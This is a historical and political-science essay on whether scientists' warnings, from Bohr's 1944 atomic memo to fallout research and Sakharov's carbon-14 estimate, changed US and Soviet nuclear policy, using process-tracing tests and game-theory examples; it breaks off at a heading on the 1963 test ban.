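# Did scientific warnings of global catastrophe ever change great-power policy?

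## How to tell whether a warning changed policy

Since 1944, scientists have warned governments about global dangers, including an atomic arms race, radioactive fallout from weapons tests, the loss of the ozone layer, nuclear winter (the months or years of cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause), asteroid impacts, pandemics and, most recently, advanced artificial intelligence. Afterwards, governments have sometimes funded research, stopped tests, signed treaties and destroyed weapons, and sometimes carried on as before. How much of this the warnings caused is disputed. Rival great powers are the hardest case, because each has a reason to continue a dangerous activity as long as the other does, even if its leaders believe the scientists.

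It is hard to tell whether a warning changed policy, partly because leaders act for several reasons at once. A president who halts a weapons programme may have listened to scientists, but may also want to save money, win an election, embarrass an opponent or get rid of a weapon that never worked well. The president's friends may then write the history, as they did after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. No scientific warning was at issue in that crisis, but it shows how early accounts can mislead. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* reports that insiders loyal to President John F. Kennedy dominated the early writing. His brother Robert drafted the classic insider account, *Thirteen Days*, to help his own campaign for president, and the Kennedy speechwriter Theodore Sorensen heavily edited it before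 publication. Material that came out by the late 1980s, which the National Security Archive has catalogued, included a transcript of a key White House meeting and details of a secret deal to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. It showed that Kennedy was much more willing to trade than the early books suggested.

### Five kinds of response

A warning is a claim by scientists, made publicly or privately before the harm occurs, that a danger could reach global scale. A worrying measurement does not count until somebody draws that conclusion from it and tells someone. *How to warn* (Meyer and Otto, 2016) similarly distinguishes signs of war and mass atrocity from actual warnings. A disaster or near miss that reveals a larger future danger is usually called a "warning shot" and is not a warning in this sense. A great power is a state whose choices alone can shift a global danger. In practice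 this has mainly meant the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia, and China.

*Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) distinguishes between warnings that officials notice, those they accept and those they act on. A minister can read a report and believe it without changing policy. Actions also vary greatly in size, so it helps to have a scale.

Suppose that biologists warn about an engineered alga. Two rival navies release it to cloud the water and hide their submarines, and the biologists think that it could spread and strip the oceans of oxygen. Either state could respond in any of these ways:

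| Step | What the state does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makes statements | The president tells the United Nations that the alga worries her. |
| 2 | Pays for studies or sets up new offices | Parliament funds an institute to measure oxygen in the oceans. |
| 3 | Takes measures worth taking whatever the rival does | The navy stops releasing the alga near its own coast, where it is killing the country's fisheries. |
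| 4 | Accepts restraint on condition that the rival does too | Both navies stop all releases, and each lets the other's inspectors sample its waters. |
| 5 | Accepts restraint at a cost, without that condition | The navy stops all releases while the rival carries on, and its submarines become easier to find. |

The scale ranks acts by how much a state risks relative to its rival, not by how much good they do, so a sensible measure at step 3 could easily save more lives than a weak treaty at step 4. The ranking depends on what a state does, so one that signs a ban but secretly keeps releasing the alga is ranked as having only made a statement.

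### Four tests of cause

Placing an act on the scale leaves open why the state did it. Political scientists usually approach that question through process tracing, which Collier, in *Understanding Process Tracing*, describes as drawing causal inferences from diagnostic pieces of evidence, often in a time sequence. A practical guide, TASO's *Process tracing*, tells researchers to establish a timeline, work out what else could have happened, and look for evidence in favour of rival explanations as well as their own. The political scientist Peter Haas gave similar advice for studying the influence of experts on governments. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the essay that opened a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, called the techniques "straightforward but painstaking". For scientists' warnings they come down to four questions:

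1. Did the warning come before the decision?
2. Did it reach the people who decided?
3. Do records from the time cite it?
4. Would rival explanations have produced the same act?

The order of events is the easiest thing to check, and it can rule out a warning as the cause at once. A warning can have changed a decision only if a decision-maker could have known about it beforehand. That may be well before publication, because scientists often show drafts to officials months earlier. If the navy cancelled the alga in March and the biologists published in June, their article could have caused the cancellation only if officials learned of its contents before they decided.

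Reach, meaning whether a warning got to the people who set policy, is harder to establish than order. A warning can get wide press coverage without ever being discussed by the four or five people who settle naval policy, and a short memo unknown to the press may reach them. Order and reach are both "hoop tests", which a claim must pass to survive, though passing proves little. *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* (2014) contrasts these with "smoking gun" evidence, which affirms an explanation without excluding others, and "doubly decisive" evidence, which affirms one explanation and rules out the rest.

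A record from the time can come close to proving that a warning changed policy. How close depends on how much likelier the record would be if the warning had mattered than if it had not. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a president who stopped the alga because of the warning would thank the scientists in a speech 80 percent of the time, and that a president who stopped it to save money would do so 60 percent of the time, because crediting scientists lends a decision some dignity. If we started at even odds, hearing the speech would raise the chance that the warning mattered to only 80/(80 + 60), or 57 percent. A secret cabinet minute that gives the warning as the reason would be stronger evidence. Perhaps historians would find one in 30 percent of cases where the warning mattered and in only 3 percent where it did not. Again starting at even odds, finding the minute would raise the chance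 to 30/33, or 91 percent. Failing to find it would lower the chance only to 42 percent, so its absence from a partly closed archive is weak evidence that the warning didn't matter.

Rival explanations take the most work to assess. Showing that the navy wanted to save money disproves the influence of the biologists only if the two explanations exclude each other. Zaks distinguishes explanations of that kind from explanations that operate side by side, where confirming one does not test the other. *Teaching Process Tracing* (2011) applies Zaks's work in classroom exercises. When explanations operate side by side, it is more useful to ask what would have happened without the warning. Perhaps the navy would have dropped the alga anyway, but five years later, or only in the Atlantic. The warning would then have changed the date or extent of the act, which is a real effect, though a smaller one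 than changing the decision itself.

Haas also recommends comparing countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not, and comparing policy before and after their involvement. This is good advice, but researchers studying great powers can only partly follow it, because there are only two or three to compare and they differ in almost every way. Conclusions about whether a warning changed policy therefore tend to be a matter of degree, and some will change as more archives open.

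### Credibility, channel and timing

If one warning passes the tests and another fails, we then need to explain why. Meyer and Otto complain that research on ignored warnings puts too much weight on political will and assumes there was nothing wrong with the warning itself. Credibility, channel and timing cover both the warning and the political will to act on it, and they let us compare dangers as different as fallout and asteroids.

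A warning is credible if decision-makers believe the finding and trust the people who bring it. They may do one without the other. An admiral, for example, may accept the oxygen measurements and still suspect the biologists of wanting to disarm the navy. Haas (2001), in *Policy Knowledge*, identifies a reputation for impartial expertise as the main source of expert networks' power. If so, scientists who campaign for a particular policy may weaken the reputation that got them a hearing. Warnings of disasters that never happen can also weaken it.

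A warning's channel is the route by which it reaches decision-makers: advisers, scientists in the rival country, parliaments, the press or international bodies. The best route varies with the political system. In *Unarmed Forces*, a study of Soviet security policy, Evangelista links a state's domestic structure to its openness to influence from transnational groups. In a highly centralised state, an outsider needs access to a few people at the top, who can then move quickly. Getting a hearing is fairly easy in a more open system, but building a coalition that can win is much harder.

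A warning can reach policy through an epistemic community, which is a network of recognised experts with an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. The network may be national or international. Haas lists four things that its members share: values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. A whole profession would not qualify, because its members may agree about methods but want quite different things. Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) argues that an American epistemic community developed the theory of nuclear arms control, that the US government adopted it as a basis for negotiation, and that it then spread to the Soviet Union. That community contained several factions, so complete agreement does not seem necessary.

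It is less clear how much such networks achieve against the interests of powerful states. Haas concedes that their influence depends strongly on the international distribution of power. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, objects that most of the research has focused narrowly on groups of scientists in single cases. Such cases can show how a network succeeded, but they provide little evidence of how often similar networks fail.

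Timing is whether the warning arrives when a remedy exists and leaders are free and willing to use it. The best-known account comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book on policymaking in the American federal government. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, explain that Kingdon saw three more or less independent streams: problems compete for attention, experts slowly work out solutions, and politics makes leaders more or less receptive. A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide. Most windows close unused. Attention jumps quickly between problems, but a workable solution takes years, so people who want a policy have to prepare it beforehand and wait. In Kingdon's theory, leaders may also keep attending to a problem only if they already know that a solution exists. A warning without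 a remedy would then have difficulty changing policy even if everyone believed it.

Kingdon's theory is popular but somewhat loose. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 3,459 journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited it, but only 334 that set out to apply it. They also report a long-standing complaint that researchers define the same terms differently. Health, governance and the environment account for 65 percent of the applications. Defence and foreign relations are grouped with many other fields that together make up 19 percent. The theory has therefore been tested much less on rival powers than on health and governance.

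### What rivalry does to a warning

A believable warning can reach the right people at a good moment and still fail to change policy because of what another state might do. A small example with two states shows why.

Suppose for now that the alga has no military use and is simply a cheap way to keep ships' hulls clean. When a state gives it up, each state avoids 30 units of harm, and the state that gave it up loses 10 units. A state that acts alone therefore gains 30 − 10 = 20. If both act, each gains 60 − 10 = 50. The table shows the results for one state, and the other faces the same choices.

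| No rivalry | The other state stops | The other state continues |
|---|---|---|
| This state stops | 50 | 20 |
| This state continues | 30 | 0 |

Stopping is better by 20 in either column, so each state stops without needing a promise from the other. Ozone loss came fairly close to this case. Haas argues in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) that scientists who influenced the United States and the largest producer of the harmful chemicals changed the conditions under which everyone else decided. In the table, only doubt about the warning could keep a state from stopping. If leaders give the warning a probability *p* of being right, stopping is the better choice when 30*p* is more than 10, so they need to think the warning only slightly more than one-third likely to be right.

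If the alga does hide submarines, a state that continues alone raises its own result by 40, from 30 to 70, and the result for the state that stopped falls by 40, from 20 to −20. If both stop or both continue, neither has an advantage and the results stay the same as before.

| With rivalry | The other state stops | The other state continues |
|---|---|---|
| This state stops | 50 | −20 |
| This state continues | 70 | 0 |

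Continuing is now better by 20 in either column, because a state that stops avoids 30 units of harm but loses 10 directly and another 40 in advantage. Both states therefore continue and get 0, although each could have had 50 if both had stopped. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. More evidence about the oceans will not help, because the table already assumes that both governments are certain of the danger.

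Scientists could change the outcome by showing that the harm is much worse than anyone thought. If a state's own restraint spares it more than 50, it again does better by stopping, even when its rival continues. Somebody could also show that the alga hides submarines badly, since an advantage below 20 no longer outweighs the benefit of stopping. A warning can do either, but being believed is not enough.

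The remaining way is a conditional agreement with verification, the means by which one state checks that another keeps its word. Suppose that both states agree to stop and that inspectors have a probability *q* of catching a cheat early enough for the other side to resume, leaving both at 0. Cheating then yields 70 × (1 − *q*) on average, against 50 for keeping the agreement, so keeping it is better once *q* is above 2/7, or about 29 percent. Inspection does not have to be perfect, at least with these numbers. It also limits the damage to a state whose partner cheats, since a 50 percent chance of detection reduces its average loss from 20 to 10. But each side must still expect the other to comply, because a state that is sure its rival will cheat does better by continuing. Adler notes that some real security agreements have helped with this by establishing rules of reciprocity and passing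 on the information that compliance requires.

The same act can therefore belong on different steps of the scale. Giving up the alga is step 3 when it only cleans hulls. When it hides submarines, giving it up under a joint agreement is step 4, and giving it up alone is step 5. Inaction can also have different explanations. Two governments that carry on after a warning may both have dismissed it, or both may believe it and be waiting for the other to act. A historian can usually tell which is true only from private records.

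## Physicists' warnings of an atomic arms race, 1944–1954

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr took the first of these warnings to the leaders of Britain and the United States in 1944. He had escaped from occupied Denmark the year before and joined the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb, in which Britain was the junior partner. Bohr expected an arms race after the war. He wanted the two governments to tell the Soviet Union, then their ally, about the project and open talks on international control of atomic energy. His July memorandum to President Franklin D. Roosevelt called for a complete exchange of information and some "guarantee of common security", but left open how anyone would verify an agreement or what would happen to existing bombs and factories (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021).

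Bohr met both of the men who could act on his advice, Prime Minister Winston Churchill on 16 May and Roosevelt on 26 August. According to a blog post by johnw, *The thinkability of nuclear weapons*, the first meeting lasted half an hour, half the time Churchill had promised, and the second an hour and a half. On 18 or 19 September the two leaders met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and agreed a short aide-mémoire on "tube alloys", the British code name for the bomb project. The text in the Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) records that the suggestion of telling the world about the project, with a view to international control, "is not accepted". It also orders enquiries into Bohr's activities.

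Personal distrust of Bohr probably mattered less than existing policy. According to the US Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, Churchill had been warning of "the threat from the east" since 1943 and wanted an Anglo-American monopoly to secure the peace. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, the British and American governments had promised not to tell third parties about the bomb without each other's consent. Bohr therefore had to persuade both leaders, and Churchill's refusal was enough to block him. The Americans closest to the project were also less suspicious of Bohr than the aide-mémoire suggests. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, reported in a *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that he and General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, both saw little danger of Bohr being indiscreet about the more secret matters.

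Bush and his colleague James Conant had reached similar conclusions about the arms race. Roosevelt never showed them the aide-mémoire, but Bush guessed its general content and warned Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, that a monopoly might drive the Soviets to extraordinary efforts. At Stimson's urging, Bush and Conant wrote a paper estimating that the Soviet Union could have a bomb in three or four years. They proposed free exchange of scientific information and an international body with access to every atomic laboratory, plant and military facility. Their paper was more concrete than Bohr's memorandum and came from trusted insiders, yet neither Bush nor Stimson forwarded it to Roosevelt. When Roosevelt died in April 1945, his successor, Harry Truman, knew nothing of the Hyde Park agreement. American officials had no authenticated text of it, and Stimson had to ask the British for a photocopy,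 according to an editorial note to *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

### The warnings of 1945

In May 1945 Stimson set up the Interim Committee, a group of senior officials, to advise on using the bomb and on postwar policy. Officials disagreed about how long an American monopoly would last. Groves thought the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb, which would make the monopoly a great asset. James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, wanted to use it to make the Soviets "more manageable". But if Bush and Conant were right, the monopoly would end almost before anybody could take advantage of it. Nobody could prove either estimate in 1945. The Soviets first tested a bomb in August 1949.

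A briefing on the committee's work at the project's Chicago laboratory on 2 June set off a "flurry of activity" (Atomic Archive, *The Manhattan Project*). Nine days later, a committee of seven scientists under James Franck completed a report (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945, *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*). They argued that scientists in other countries already knew the basic facts, so the bomb could stay secret for a few years at most, and that an arms race was certain without effective international control. They opposed a surprise attack on a Japanese city, partly because it would make such control harder to negotiate, and suggested a demonstration first.

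Franck carried the report to Washington but did not get to see Stimson. On 16 June, the Interim Committee's scientific advisers, who included J. Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, rejected a demonstration because they could think of none likely to end the war. But they wanted the government to tell the Soviets about the bomb, and the committee recommended that Truman do so and suggest future talks. At the Potsdam conference on 24 July, Truman mentioned to Stalin a new weapon of unusually destructive force but said nothing about talks. That remark was the most the scientists' advice achieved, even though it had arrived in time and reached the president through his own officials.

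Leo Szilard, another of the Chicago seven, had even less success. His petition of 17 July, with 70 signatures, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the full terms. It also warned that a country that set the precedent of using it might open the door to devastation on an unimaginable scale. Groves held on to the petition until 1 August, a week after the army had issued the order to use the bombs, and the warning failed because Truman never saw it.

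After Hiroshima, Stimson adopted much of the scientists' case. In July he had advised Truman to "go slowly" in sharing anything with a police state. On 11 September, in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson (1945) told the president that he had changed his mind. He proposed approaching Moscow directly, after talking to the British, about limiting the bomb as an instrument of war. The United States would stop work on bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did too, which would have been step 4 on the scale. Patterson summarised and supported the proposal in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*.

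Byrnes moved in the same direction that autumn, but for a different reason. Zaidi and Dafoe write that he accepted a cooperative approach after realising that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviets. He then adopted, with changes, a plan that Bush had written in November. In December, Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

### The plans of 1946

Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, to prepare an American position. The committee turned to five consultants, with David Lilienthal as chairman and Oppenheimer as the leading physicist. They wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal plan.

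The consultants started from the view that inspection alone would not work. A plant that refines uranium for power stations can also serve a bomb programme, so inspectors would have to follow the material everywhere and guess at the owner's intentions. They proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority should own all uranium mines and refineries and run every dangerous activity itself. Any government found running such a plant would then be in breach, whatever it said the plant was for. States could still operate power stations, under licence, with "denatured" fuel that supposedly could not go into bombs. (This turned out to be technically impossible.)

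The Authority would also spread its facilities across countries, so that if the plan collapsed, each power could seize the plants on its own soil and none would have a large head start. The United States would keep making bombs until the Authority existed, and would then hand over its weapons, materials and factories in phases.

Truman's government chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal at the UN. Baruch rewrote important parts of it and presented his version on 14 June. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that put the steps in the opposite order.

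| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous work | The Authority, including all mining and refining | The Authority, but private firms mine and refine | National governments |
| What happens first | States set up the Authority | States submit to a survey of their raw materials | States ban the bomb and destroy stocks within three months |
| What happens to a cheat | Other states fall back on the plants on their own soil | Swift punishment, with no veto | Punishment under the cheat's own laws, with the veto intact |

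Each official plan required the other side to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviets would have revealed their resources while the Americans still had all their bombs and could withdraw with little to lose. According to the Department of Energy, Gromyko's plan would have had the Americans disarm before anyone considered measures to ensure compliance. Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, called the Soviet proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" and inspection the basic issue (*The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, 1946). Baruch nonetheless spent much of his effort on the veto. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto probably had no strategic value, since the only real sanction against a great power that broke the agreement would have been a threat of war.

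Stalin's cables from that autumn show a small concession. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, complained to Moscow that his side looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that "strict international control was necessary", and on 9 November he approved adding inspection bodies to the Soviet proposal. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* says the timing was presumably no coincidence. But Skobeltsyn's letter was advice on how to negotiate, and the Soviet bomb project continued throughout. At the end of December the commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council made the vote meaningless.

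### Would better access have helped?

Poor access to leaders explains why Szilard's petition failed and partly explains why the Franck Report did. It does not explain the other failures well, because Bohr spoke to Roosevelt and Churchill in person, and Oppenheimer helped write the plan on which the United States based its official policy.

Szilard wanted to write to Stalin privately, but could not get permission under the Logan Act of 1799, which restricts private dealings with foreign governments. He published the letter instead, as he explains in *To Stalin*. Regular private contact between scientists on the two sides came only later.

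Stalin's spies had already told him about the bomb project, so he did not need to hear of it from Bohr or Truman. According to a review in The New York Review of Books of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb, Soviet intelligence obtained the British committee report that judged a bomb feasible. Stalin decided to resume nuclear research in 1942, while German armies were advancing into his country, and ordered a crash programme in August 1945. He would therefore have learned little about the weapon from an early approach, but he might have learned something about American intentions. For that reason, Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) asks whether Stalin would have been more conciliatory after the war if his allies had been franker. The question remains open because nobody tried such an approach.

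Rivalry would probably have defeated the plan of 1946 even with perfect access, although the case for saying the same about 1944 is weaker. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. Gromyko was recalling his own failed negotiation, so he had some reason to make failure look inevitable, but the Soviet crash programme supports his account. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it, though they caution that historians have written much less about the Soviet side.

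### The hydrogen bomb

The decision on the hydrogen bomb is a better test of whether scientists' warnings changed policy, because this time the scientists were the government's official advisers. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to begin an all-out effort to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. On 30 October the eight members present unanimously advised against it.

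They disagreed about the conditions. Six of them thought that the United States should never build the bomb, which might become "a weapon of genocide". They argued that if the Soviets built one anyway, America's large stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. They were recommending step 5, restraint whatever the rival did. Fermi and Isidor Rabi preferred to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, because other countries could probably detect a test from outside. Their proposal was step 4, with simpler verification than any of the 1946 plans.

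Truman received the advice but took neither course, because he feared being second. Other physicists, notably Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, were lobbying for the bomb, as were senior officers and members of Congress. On 31 January 1950 Truman met the three officials he had asked to review the question. By the usual account, the meeting lasted about seven minutes, and Truman asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, heard that they could, and said that in that case there was no choice.

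That fear was reasonable. In July 1953 Avraami Zavenyagin, a senior official of the Soviet project, told the party's Central Committee that the Americans had begun work on the hydrogen bomb at Truman's order and that "we took it up as well". But Soviet work had begun in 1948, so American restraint could not have prevented it from starting. Whether Stalin would have accepted a pledge to stop before testing is unknown, because Truman never offered one. The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a transportable hydrogen bomb the following August.

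### Moscow, 1954

On 12 March 1954 Georgy Malenkov, the Soviet premier and then the leading figure in the government, said in an election speech that a war with modern weapons "would mean the end of world civilization". Soviet doctrine held that a new war would destroy only capitalism, and Time's *The Cold War* reported that to the Russians "this was news". Within weeks Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, and three other senior physicists had written a secret draft article making much the same point. Because the draft came after the speech, it does not show that the physicists had persuaded Malenkov.

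Yuri Smirnov and Vladislav Zubok, writing in the Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (1994), provide the dates to check this.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 December 1953 | President Eisenhower warns the UN of the nuclear danger and proposes sharing fissile material for peaceful use |
| 1 March 1954 | The United States explodes a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb in the Pacific |
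| 11 March | News breaks that the test forced unplanned evacuations |
| 12 March | Malenkov gives his speech |
| 27 March | The United States explodes a second hydrogen bomb |
| End of March | The physicists finish their draft, which mentions both explosions |
| 1 April | Their minister, Vyacheslav Malyshev, sends it to Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, with copies to Malenkov and Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov |
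| Late April | Malenkov publicly retreats |

The finished article came too late to have caused the speech. Smirnov and Zubok think Malyshev or Kurchatov had probably told Malenkov the gist earlier, which is plausible but a conjecture. Malenkov could also have drawn his conclusion from Eisenhower's speech or the news from the Pacific. Politics could also explain the speech, since Malenkov wanted faster growth in consumer goods, and the claim that nobody could win a war was a convenient argument for spending less on heavy industry. Khrushchev later told the Central Committee that another of Malenkov's speeches was designed "to buy personal popularity" (transcript, UMD Digital Archive), but he was attacking a rival, so this is weak evidence of what Malenkov wanted in March.

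In the draft, Kurchatov and his colleagues wrote that defence against hydrogen bombs was practically impossible and that exploding around a hundred of them could make life impossible everywhere on Earth. That claim, based on the spread of radioactive fallout, considerably overestimated the danger. They called for a complete ban on the military use of atomic energy. They also attacked Eisenhower's proposal, arguing that power stations would produce material for more bombs. The Soviet leadership used this criticism but suppressed the rest of the article. Molotov included the criticism in the formal Soviet reply to Washington, and he or Khrushchev, or both, presumably vetoed publication.

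At a party meeting in April, both men sharply criticised Malenkov. He then announced that any atomic attack would lead to the "collapse of the capitalist social system". When the party demoted him early in 1955, its list of his errors, now in the Wilson Center's digital archive, included the sentence about civilisation. Molotov asked why anyone should build socialism if everyone must die, and suggested supplying coffins for all.

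Khrushchev soon adopted the view he had condemned. In 1956 the party congress replaced the doctrine that a new world war was inevitable with "peaceful coexistence". Smirnov and Zubok infer that the physicists' warnings had influenced him, and here the timing makes that possible, since he had received their article two years earlier. But he also learned about the bomb from others, including his defence minister, Marshal Georgy Zhukov. In September 1954 Zhukov had supervised an exercise in which a plane dropped a real atomic bomb and 44,000 soldiers then fought a mock battle at the site. He told Eisenhower the next summer that he had personally seen how lethal the weapon was. The new doctrine was still only a statement, the first step on the scale. In November 1956 the Soviet government reminded Britain and France that its rockets could reach them, and the world's nuclear stockpile grew from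 fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

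## Radioactive fallout and the 1963 test ban

In 1954, Kurchatov and his colleagues warned about fallout from a future war. Fallout is the radioactive dust that a nuclear explosion throws into the air. By then, dust from weapons tests was already falling on people thousands of kilometres from any test site.

One of the most dangerous ingredients of fallout is strontium-90, which forms when uranium or plutonium atoms split. A large explosion carries it into the stratosphere, where winds spread it around the globe before it comes down, mostly with rain. Cows eat the contaminated grass and children drink the milk. Strontium behaves chemically like calcium, so the body builds it into bones and teeth, where it irradiates the surrounding tissue. Growing children absorb the most. Half of the strontium-90 remains after about 29 years.

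The American test of 1 March 1954, code-named Castle Bravo, made fallout a public issue. It yielded 15 megatons (the energy of 15 million tonnes of TNT), about two and a half times what its designers expected. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited atolls in the Marshall Islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator died that September. Within weeks of the test, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. Scientists can claim only part of the credit for what followed, because the alarm came from the test itself rather than from a scientific warning.

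### The tooth survey and the UN committee

In 1958 a group of scientists and volunteers in St Louis, Missouri, began collecting baby teeth. These teeth form around the time of birth, so they record how much strontium-90 a child absorbed then. Parents had sent in about 320,000 teeth by 1970. The US Public Health Service paid for a laboratory, which started work in 1961, according to the Missouri Encyclopedia. The survey's best-known result, reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Incisors in the heartland*, is that the average St Louis child born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as one born in 1950. The survey measured exposure but did not check whether the children became ill.

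The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014) credits the survey with persuading President Kennedy to sign the 1963 test ban treaty. The survey's famous result, for children born in 1963, cannot have persuaded him, because children start losing their baby teeth at about six and the laboratory could not have tested those teeth until about 1969. In 1963 it had results only for children born in the 1950s, when levels were lower.

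Alvarez and Mangano (2022) make the more modest claim that the tooth survey played an important part in ratification. This at least fits the dates, because the physician Eric Reiss presented the survey's results to the Senate after negotiators had agreed on the treaty. But the Senate approved the treaty by 80 to 19, well above the required two-thirds, so the survey probably did not decide the outcome.

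The United Nations set up a scientific committee on radiation in 1955. In its first report, in August 1958, the committee concluded that even very small doses might cause genetic harm and that reducing exposure would benefit health, but most members rejected a Soviet proposal to call for an end to testing. In its second report, in 1962, the committee stated that ending tests would benefit present and future generations.

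### Sakharov's estimate

Andrei Sakharov, one of the main designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, worked out how many people nuclear tests would eventually harm. His June 1958 paper, *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects* (reprinted 1990), focused on carbon-14 instead of strontium. Every nuclear explosion releases neutrons, which turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14. Plants absorb the carbon-14, which stays radioactive for thousands of years, and people eat the plants.

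For each megaton exploded in the atmosphere, Sakharov reasoned as follows:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon-14 dose to one human body, if it lived for as long as the carbon lasts | | 0.00075 roentgen |
| Dose to everyone | × 30 billion people | 22.5 million person-roentgens |
| Hereditary disease | × 1 case per 10,000 person-roentgens | about 2,200 cases |
| Cancer and other effects included | × 3 | 6,600 cases |
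| Strontium-90 and caesium-137 included | × 1.5 | about 10,000 cases |

The 30 billion was Sakharov's guess at the average world population over the coming millennia. He assumed that the tests up to then totaled 50 megatons, which at 10,000 victims per megaton gave 500,000 victims. In October 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a single bomb of about that size, which he had helped to design. At the same rate, that test would also eventually harm 500,000 people. But nearly all of its energy came from fusion, which produces no strontium, so counting only the victims of carbon-14, 6,600 per megaton or 330,000 in total, probably gives a better estimate.

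The result depends on Sakharov's assumption that no dose is harmless and that the number of victims is proportional to the total dose, however thinly it is spread. On his figures, someone who lived for 60 years after 50 megatons of tests would receive about 0.0003 roentgen from carbon-14, compared with about 10 from natural sources. Carbon-14 from the tests would have about 40 victims a year at first, among 30 billion people, or none if doses that small do no harm. Nobody could identify the individual victims.

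Defenders of testing pointed out that cosmic rays gave people a larger dose than the tests did. Sakharov replied that the tests still added to the world's suffering, and that two world wars had added less than 10 percent to the century's death rate, but this did not make war normal. Others compared fallout to car accidents. He answered that cars improve people's lives and careless drivers can be punished, while fallout harmed neutral countries and future generations, who had no defence.

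Sakharov's estimate has held up fairly well. In *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* (2022), the physicist Frank von Hippel applied it to the 440 megatons that all countries eventually exploded in the atmosphere and got 3 million victims of carbon-14. Using later UN dose figures and American risk estimates, he got between 1.3 and 5.2 million. Sakharov had assumed too large a population but too low a risk of cancer, and the errors roughly cancelled out. The modern figures still depend on the assumption that risk is proportional to dose, and von Hippel notes that the extra cases will be too few to detect statistically.

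### How the warnings reached governments

The American chemist Linus Pauling took his warning to the public. In January 1958 he gave the United Nations a petition, signed by more than 9,000 scientists, for an international agreement to stop nuclear testing. Later that year he estimated that carbon-14 from 30 megatons of tests would cause 55,000 children to be born with gross defects. That is about 1,800 per megaton, close to Sakharov's estimate of 2,200 cases of hereditary disease per megaton. But the two warnings did not reinforce each other because, von Hippel explains, nobody outside the Soviet weapons programme had heard of Sakharov and the West took no public notice of his paper.

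Pauling's campaigning made him both famous and suspect. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee demanded the names of the people who had helped him collect signatures, and he refused to give them. President Eisenhower had meanwhile been listening to Edward Teller, who argued that further tests would produce "clean" bombs with almost no fallout. Sakharov wrote his paper partly to answer this claim, pointing out that even a pure fusion bomb produces carbon-14.

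Sakharov had direct access to Khrushchev, but his objections had little effect. In July 1961, when Khrushchev told the weapons scientists that tests would resume, Sakharov passed him a note objecting. Khrushchev answered in front of the others that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov. The next year Sakharov telephoned Khrushchev to try to stop a test that he thought merely duplicated another, but it went ahead.

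A third group of scientists had more effect, with a finding about detecting tests rather than about health. In January 1958 Eisenhower approved studies of what the United States would lose from a test halt, what the Soviet Union would lose, and whether anyone could monitor a halt. The Ad Hoc Working Group (1958) delivered all three studies in March, and none was about fallout. That summer, experts from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva to discuss monitoring. They agreed that about 170 land stations, with some ships, could detect explosions down to about five kilotons if inspectors could visit suspicious sites. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a ban and suspend American tests for a year. In Kingdon's theory, a problem needs a workable solution, and the experts had supplied one.

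### From moratorium to treaty

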